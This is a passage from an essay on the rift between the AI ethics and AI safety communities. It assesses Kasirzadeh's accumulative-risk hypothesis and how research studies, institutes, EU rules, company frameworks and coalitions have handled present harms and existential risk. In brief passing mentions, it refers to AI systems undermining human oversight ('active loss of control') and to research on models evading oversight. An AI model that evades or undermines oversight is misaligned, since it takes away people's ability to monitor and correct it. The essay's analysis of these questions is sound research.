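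Most of these papers are not about present harms either. Silva and Oduro found that 11.3% of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mention race, six of them only in passing, and none mentions Black or African-diaspora communities.

The definitions partly explain this result. Silva and Oduro told their language model to count most research on social bias as ethics, so a paper about racism in chatbots would seldom have counted as safety. They acknowledge this problem and also checked the wording of abstracts regardless of field. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Even when papers show that methods for removing toxic language harm speakers of African American English, they describe this failure of a safety measure as a matter of ethics. The ethics literature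 is only slightly better at identifying who is affected, since 77 of its 4,226 papers name Black communities.

Silva and Oduro interpret these counts through the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he stood for all humanity. They conclude that whether researchers call a harm "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who suffers it rather than how severe it is. The counts are consistent with this conclusion but can't establish it, because 37% of safety papers describe no harm to anybody. A paper about the mathematics of a neural network may leave out Black people because it doesn't discuss people at all.

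They also warn against using their findings to justify absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms". People who use Kasirzadeh's hypothesis to bring research on bias into AI safety could easily do this by asking only whether racism weakens systemic resilience.

### What researchers say they value

Finding out whether present harms weaken a society requires studying people, which safety researchers rarely do. About 1% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's collection use data from participants, compared with about 10% of the ethics papers. To investigate why, Bo and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers and surveyed 93. In every discipline, researchers were more likely to think research with human participants was worth doing than to do it. The main obstacles were time and money. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another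 had been unable to run a study of how people interact with AI that would have cost $300,000.

The survey also asked people to rate four risks: programmers losing their skills, languages dying out, biased decisions and human extinction. Respondents rated biased decisions and extinction highest, and those from different disciplines did not differ significantly in how large they thought the risks were. If this were true of both communities as a whole, disagreement about the size of the risks could explain little of their conflict.

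But this may well not be true of the two communities. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that people attend partly to meet the other side. They sorted respondents by discipline, so a technical researcher might work on fairness and a philosopher on extinction. With only 93 people, they could easily have missed a real difference. Even at this conference, one interviewee felt that "the safety groups have money and presence", and agreeing on risk ratings would not resolve that complaint about resources.

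### Who cites the hypothesis

Researchers have begun to use Kasirzadeh's vocabulary, mostly to classify risks. The clearest case is a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, in which Grey and Segerie cite her for the distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" failures but use the terms differently. They call a failure decisive when connected systems that have already become vulnerable pass a tipping point and collapse quickly, as in the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. This is very close to what Kasirzadeh means by accumulative, and her MISTER scenario would count as decisive under their definition.

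Grey and Segerie's accumulative risks are slower declines that need not end in collapse: the erosion of shared knowledge, the concentration of power, mass unemployment, the permanent lock-in of today's values, and growing dependence on machines. They discuss disinformation and surveillance under these headings, but they give bias no heading of its own. A student could therefore learn Kasirzadeh's terms from this chapter without learning that she meant them to connect AI safety with the central concern of AI ethics.

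*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines "gradual or accumulative loss of control" in almost the same words that Kasirzadeh uses for her hypothesis, but it models a pathway in which AI replaces human workers, who can then no longer afford what they need to survive. Jedlička likewise treats Kasirzadeh's hypothesis as an account of gradual disempowerment. Li and colleagues use only the word "accumulative", which they apply to the risks of everyday chatbot use.

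Bo and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh as one of several researchers who have tried to map and close the gap between the communities. But Roytburg and Miller, who want to unite the two fields, don't cite her paper. Neither do Silva and Oduro, who argue that anti-Black racism is catastrophic in itself. These examples are too few to represent everyone who has read the paper, but those that cite it use it to describe kinds of risk or the divide between the communities. None uses it to start a joint project on a particular harm.

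### How to test whether it changes anything

None of the four studies can show what effect the hypothesis has had. Kasirzadeh's preprint appeared in January 2024. Roytburg and Miller's collection begins in 2020, the ethics half of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's begins in 2018, and both end in 2025. Researchers usually finish a conference paper months before they present it. Most researchers in these collections therefore could not have read about the hypothesis before writing, and the others had little time to respond.

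Silva and Oduro found that the share of safety abstracts mentioning harm to people was 10.6% in 2020–2022 and 11.3% in 2023–2025, so the field as a whole did not turn towards present harms. Even a large rise would have been weak evidence of Kasirzadeh's influence, because ChatGPT's release and many other events in those years could have caused it. The study lacks a comparison group of similar researchers who did not come across the hypothesis.

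One could construct a comparison group from publications. Suppose that joint work makes up 2% of people's papers before they cite Kasirzadeh and 5% afterwards. Among similar authors who never cite her, it rises from 2% to 4% over the same years. The hypothesis might then account for only one of the three percentage points of increase. Even that estimate could be too high, since people already planning joint work are more likely to look for a paper that justifies it.

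An experiment would avoid this problem by randomly assigning researchers from both communities to read one of three texts. The first would explain the accumulative hypothesis. The second would argue that the communities should support the same policies even without shared reasons, as Stix and Maas recommend. The third would discuss AI but not the divide. If the first two texts worked equally well, Kasirzadeh's causal claim would add nothing to an ordinary appeal for cooperation.

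Because the conflict is over resources, having participants divide real grant money among several projects would reveal more than asking whether they now feel friendlier towards the other side. The options should include a joint project, one on loss of control, one on biased welfare algorithms, and one on a harm with no plausible connection to collapse, such as software that cheats workers of their wages. The results could show whether both communities give more to each other's work or only one does. If people who had read about the hypothesis gave less to the wage project than the other groups did, that would support the worry that the hypothesis leads people to neglect harms that threaten nobody beyond their direct victims.

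The organisers should also check a year later who had applied for joint funding, because the effect of reading a single text may fade quickly. If 5% of researchers would apply anyway, then by the standard calculation the organisers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. That is nearly 1,300 people altogether, about fourteen times as many as Bo and colleagues surveyed.

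A foundation could run a simpler version with its own call for joint projects. It would randomly split a large set of university departments in half, then send one half a call that explains the accumulative hypothesis and the other a call that only describes the practical problems to solve. It could then count how many applications from each half came from teams with members from both communities.

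## What institutes, lawmakers, funders and campaigners have done

Institutes, legislatures and foundations decide which work on AI ethics and AI safety gets staff, money and legal force. Some now handle present harms and existential risk together, while others have recently separated the two. None of those discussed here has said that it changed its work because of the accumulative hypothesis. When the ethics and safety communities have worked together, it has mostly been because they wanted the same policy or had the same opponent.

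### An association for both communities

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has the clearest claim to have joined the AI ethics and AI safety communities. CDAC Network, an affiliated humanitarian organisation, says the association grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and that governments' efforts to cooperate on AI lost momentum after the summit. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for warning about losing control of AI, led a steering committee from May 2024. The association now has more than 2,000 members.

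Its governing council includes people from both communities. One committee member is Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who co-wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper with Gebru and Bender. Another is Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects people and society. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has become an affiliate.

Mitchell and Hinton both took part in the association's first conference, in February 2025, less than two years after Hinton called Gebru's concerns less "existentially serious" than his own. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association For Safe And Ethical AI* describes a "sense of existential urgency" among speakers as different as these two, though Mitchell could feel that urgency without sharing Hinton's fear of extinction. That same month, Mitchell and three colleagues argued in *Fully Autonomous AI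 Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow as they hand more control to a system. Many safety researchers would welcome that conclusion, which doesn't depend on any theory of how societies collapse.

The 58 papers in the Proceedings of IASEAI Conference, published in July 2026, range from fairness in recommendation systems, privacy and companies' environmental claims to AI models' ability to evade oversight and a proposed treaty against building superintelligence too early. Judging by the titles, most papers address either AI ethics or AI safety, but not both, so the programme is mainly an example of what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalised coexistence. Roytburg and Miller's study of the divide between the two fields is an exception. Anna Neumann and Jatinder Singh argue in another paper that safety evaluations need to consider cascading effects, which are central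 to Kasirzadeh's account of collapse.

The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) announces a grant of $1.95 million to the association for general support. The institute, best known for its concern about existential risk, is therefore funding an organisation that also publishes research on bias. The grant summary describes the association's mission as making AI systems safe and ethical, but it does not suggest that unethical systems might contribute to an existential catastrophe.

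It is less clear how equal the partnership is. A representative of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy who attended the first conference wrote in *IASEAI '25* (2025) that it mainly brought together people "already committed to AI safety". The second conference, in 2026, attracted more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. Attendance figures cannot show whether ethics researchers influence how the association spends its money. A breakdown of its budget and staff by subject would be better evidence.

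### An international report that cites the hypothesis

Kasirzadeh's paper has had its clearest official recognition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. The report is the second edition of a scientific assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for it. Kasirzadeh was one of its writers, as were several others who had tried to connect AI ethics and AI safety. Carina Prunkl was a lead writer, Ben Bucknall led a chapter, and Charlotte Stix was in the writing group. The senior advisers included Hinton, Narayanan and Alondra Nelson.

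Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report's scope to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable general-purpose AI. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had also covered, so the report does not treat the two communities' concerns together, despite its range of contributors. They explain that uncertainty is greatest at the frontier and that they wanted to complement other assessments, including one by a new United Nations scientific panel. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists the panel's preliminary report, dated 1 July 2026.

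This division of labour is reasonable if the problems are separate. If they interact, as Kasirzadeh thinks, somebody also has to study how the harms covered by one assessment affect the dangers covered by the other.

The report still covers many present harms, such as fraud, sexual images made without consent, and political manipulation. It also covers systemic risks, which Bengio and colleagues define as risks from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society. They discuss two of these, damage to the labour market and damage to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to form their own judgements and act on them. As an example of harm to autonomy, they cite a study in which clinicians became worse at finding tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. A hospital with such clinicians would cope less well if its AI system failed, which is a modest example of how resilience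 might decline.

Bengio and colleagues take up the accumulative hypothesis in their discussion of autonomy. Citing Kasirzadeh, they write that harms to individuals might build up across connected economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold and affect society more broadly. They call these possibilities "highly speculative" and say that nobody has the methods to detect or measure such effects. They don't mention human extinction or permanent collapse in this passage.

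Extreme outcomes appear mainly in a separate discussion of loss of control. It concentrates on what Bengio and colleagues call active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. They leave the passive kind, in which people gradually give up control by relying too heavily on AI, to the discussion of autonomy. The report therefore contains both halves of Kasirzadeh's argument but has only a few sentences on how she proposes one leads to the other, which fairly reflects the evidence.

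The chapter on risk management comes closer to joining the two concerns. Bengio and colleagues define societal resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, and apply this framework to dangers of very different sizes. A society might resist fake media by teaching people to judge what they see, and recover from it by issuing corrections. It might resist an engineered disease by screening orders for dangerous DNA, and recover by using stockpiled medicines.

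They also explain how weaknesses in one system can hold back another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work. This account is very similar to Kasirzadeh's view of connected systems, but without her conclusion that the failure of those systems could be existential. A government could accept the framework and improve its railways without deciding whether that conclusion is true.

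Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and they found little evidence about which resilience measures work against AI. Their report is an official assessment that includes the hypothesis, but it does not require anyone to act on it.

### The British institute drops bias

The British government's AI Security Institute, which provides the secretariat for the international report, has narrowed its own remit. When the government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised that the institute would examine risks ranging from social harms like bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. Both the AI ethics and AI safety communities could have supported that mandate.

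In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had explicitly excluded bias from the renamed institute's scope.

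The government favoured harms that involve crime or national security, including present harms such as fraud and child abuse, so it did not simply choose future dangers over current ones. It excluded some harms that are politically contentious. A biased hiring program may also break the law, but it is rarely a matter for the security services. Had the government followed the accumulative hypothesis, it would instead have divided the subjects by whether the harms weaken society as a whole.

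Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the new name mostly made an existing priority official. But the official exclusion still affects researchers who hope to study discrimination there, because they can no longer cite the institute's mandate to support their work.

Disinformation has received more attention from the institute than bias has. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them from the institute, published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* in *Science* in December 2025. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, they found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The institute can study this as a security threat and leave it to others to decide who may say what.

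The institute also funds work on resilience. Bengio and colleagues report that it awarded grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects on safeguarding societal systems. The government announced this programme in 2024, before the change of name. The grants show that the institute continued to support research on wider effects, but not that it later reconsidered excluding bias. The programme's stated aim was to protect society as AI spreads, which is reason enough to fund it whether or not the damage could ever be existential.

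### Four mandatory risks in Europe

The European Union's AI Act deals with most present harms through its rules on high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select staff or banks use to judge borrowers. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with those rules. Bengio and colleagues list Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed it.

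For the most capable models, the code requires companies to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Earlier drafts also required them to assess large-scale discrimination, but in March 2025 the drafters moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. The final code is slightly stricter than the March version because companies must look for other possible systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination, and assess any they identify.

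Companies therefore have different duties for the three main present harms. They have to assess at least some disinformation, because it can count as harmful manipulation if it targets large populations. They must also consider bias and surveillance, but a company that decides its model poses no systemic risk of either kind doesn't have to assess them further. That decision might be correct for the model, but discrimination often depends on how a bank or employer uses it, and the developer may know very little about that.

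The code's wording also makes it sound closer to Kasirzadeh's proposal than it is. As Bengio and colleagues point out, "systemic risk" in the AI Act means large-scale harm from general-purpose models, whereas their own report uses the term for the effects of widespread use. Helping a terrorist make a nerve agent is therefore a systemic risk under the Act but is classed as malicious use in the report. Under the code, each company mostly assesses its own models, though somebody who hears that Europe requires companies to assess systemic risks might think that officials are watching for many small harms to add up.

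Companies that sign the code promise to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, which could help officials notice harms that accumulate. If eight companies each reported a minor failure in hospital software, officials might notice a pattern that none of the companies could see. Kasirzadeh's distributed monitoring would also need similar information from the hospitals.

The EU has since delayed its rules on high-risk systems. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before many of these rules were due to apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the start dates moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The postponed duties include checking training data for bias and making sure that a person can oversee the system.

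Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. Europe will have had rules on the loss of control of an advanced model for 28 months before it starts to enforce its main safeguards against biased hiring programs. The European Commission proposed delaying those safeguards because the technical standards that companies needed were late, and because it wanted to reduce the burden on business. Nobody has shown that fear of extinction contributed, so the delay does not clearly support the distraction argument.

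The Omnibus weakened some protections against present harms, but it also banned AI apps that create sexual images of people without their consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* confirms that the ban took effect in December 2026. Legislators acted on a visible harm to particular people and did not need to be persuaded that it endangered civilisation.

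### What companies promise to hold back for

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. In these frameworks, a company typically names a dangerous ability, describes how it will test models for that ability, and says what safeguards it will add before releasing a model that has it.

Of the three present harms, disinformation comes closest to being covered by companies' frameworks, but companies disagree about whether to include it. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. Neither updated framework had a threshold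 for bias or surveillance.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested new models for bias and published the results. But a company can still release a model that favours one group of job applicants over another and try to improve the next one, whereas the framework requires stronger safeguards before the release of a model that could help a novice to make a biological weapon.

Setting a threshold for each model is also a poor way to control harm that builds up across many models. Bengio and colleagues describe this problem for models that anyone can download, and Vredenburgh raised it about regulators who approve systems one at a time. To deal with it, companies would have to consider what their competitors have already released, and none is well placed to do that alone.

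### Money for resilience

Governments and companies have begun to fund resilience under that name. The table gives the commitments that Bengio and colleagues report.

| Funder | Commitment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Research such as marking AI-generated media, and public education |
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Safeguarding societal systems |
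| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact |
| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Several causes, including technical work on AI resilience |

The OpenAI Foundation's pledge is far larger than the others, but it also covers health research, and the total doesn't show how much will go to resilience. The three smaller company commitments come to $62 million. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, more than 500 times as much.

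Most of this money is for existing problems, such as people losing work or being fooled by a fake video. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis would give funders another reason to fund this work, but none of the stated purposes includes existential risk or requires anyone to check whether a project makes society more resilient. Suppose a charity spends $1 million teaching pensioners to recognise fake videos. It will probably test whether they spot more fakes afterwards. To test Kasirzadeh's claim, it would also have to check whether towns that received the lessons followed official advice better than other towns in the next flood.

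A grant programme at the Future of Life Institute comes closer to spending AI safety money on an AI ethics concern. In its recommendations for the 2025 Paris summit, the institute said it was funding academics to work on reducing the concentration of power in the AI industry (Future of Life Institute, 2024). AI ethics researchers have complained about that concentration for years. People worried about existential risk have a different reason to oppose it, which is that a very small group in control of advanced AI might be impossible to remove. This route to catastrophe is direct and doesn't require many smaller harms to accumulate.

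### Campaigns against common opponents

The most effective recent alliance in the United States formed to stop a 2025 attempt by Republicans in Congress to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. It included the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on catastrophic risks as well as deepfakes. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

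Many people in AI ethics wanted states to be able to act against discrimination and deepfakes, while many in AI safety wanted states to regulate the most capable models. The ban threatened both, so the two groups could oppose it without agreeing on which mattered more. Stix and Maas recommended this kind of agreement without shared reasons. Such allies may have little to keep them together once the threat passes, but this threat soon returned when President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

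Armangau (2025), in *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders*, reported that members of the European Parliament, former heads of state and leading AI researchers had called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on binding international limits for the most dangerous uses of AI. They listed present and future dangers together, including engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations.

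The call did connect these dangers, but in the opposite direction from Kasirzadeh. It warned that AI might soon far surpass human abilities and make all of these dangers worse. In her hypothesis, the harms come first and need only fairly ordinary AI. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could accept her hypothesis but would have trouble with the call's reasoning, though they might still sign it to get a ban on mass surveillance.

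*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has an even more varied group of supporters. Safety campaigners such as ControlAI and Pause AI endorsed it, as did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, several religious organisations, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for human rights and democratic values in AI policy. Its stated common purpose is "keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence". Both actors whose studios want to replace them with digital copies and people who fear a machine takeover can support that.

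Many of these supporters represent workers, parents and religious believers rather than AI ethics researchers. The declaration therefore suggests that safety campaigners can find allies among people AI may harm, but it is weaker evidence that the two research communities have reconciled. In 2025 Kasirzadeh predicted that a broader conception of AI safety would make coalitions easier to build, because it would recognise the knowledge of more kinds of experts. The coalitions described here formed around demands broad enough to support without first agreeing on what AI safety means.
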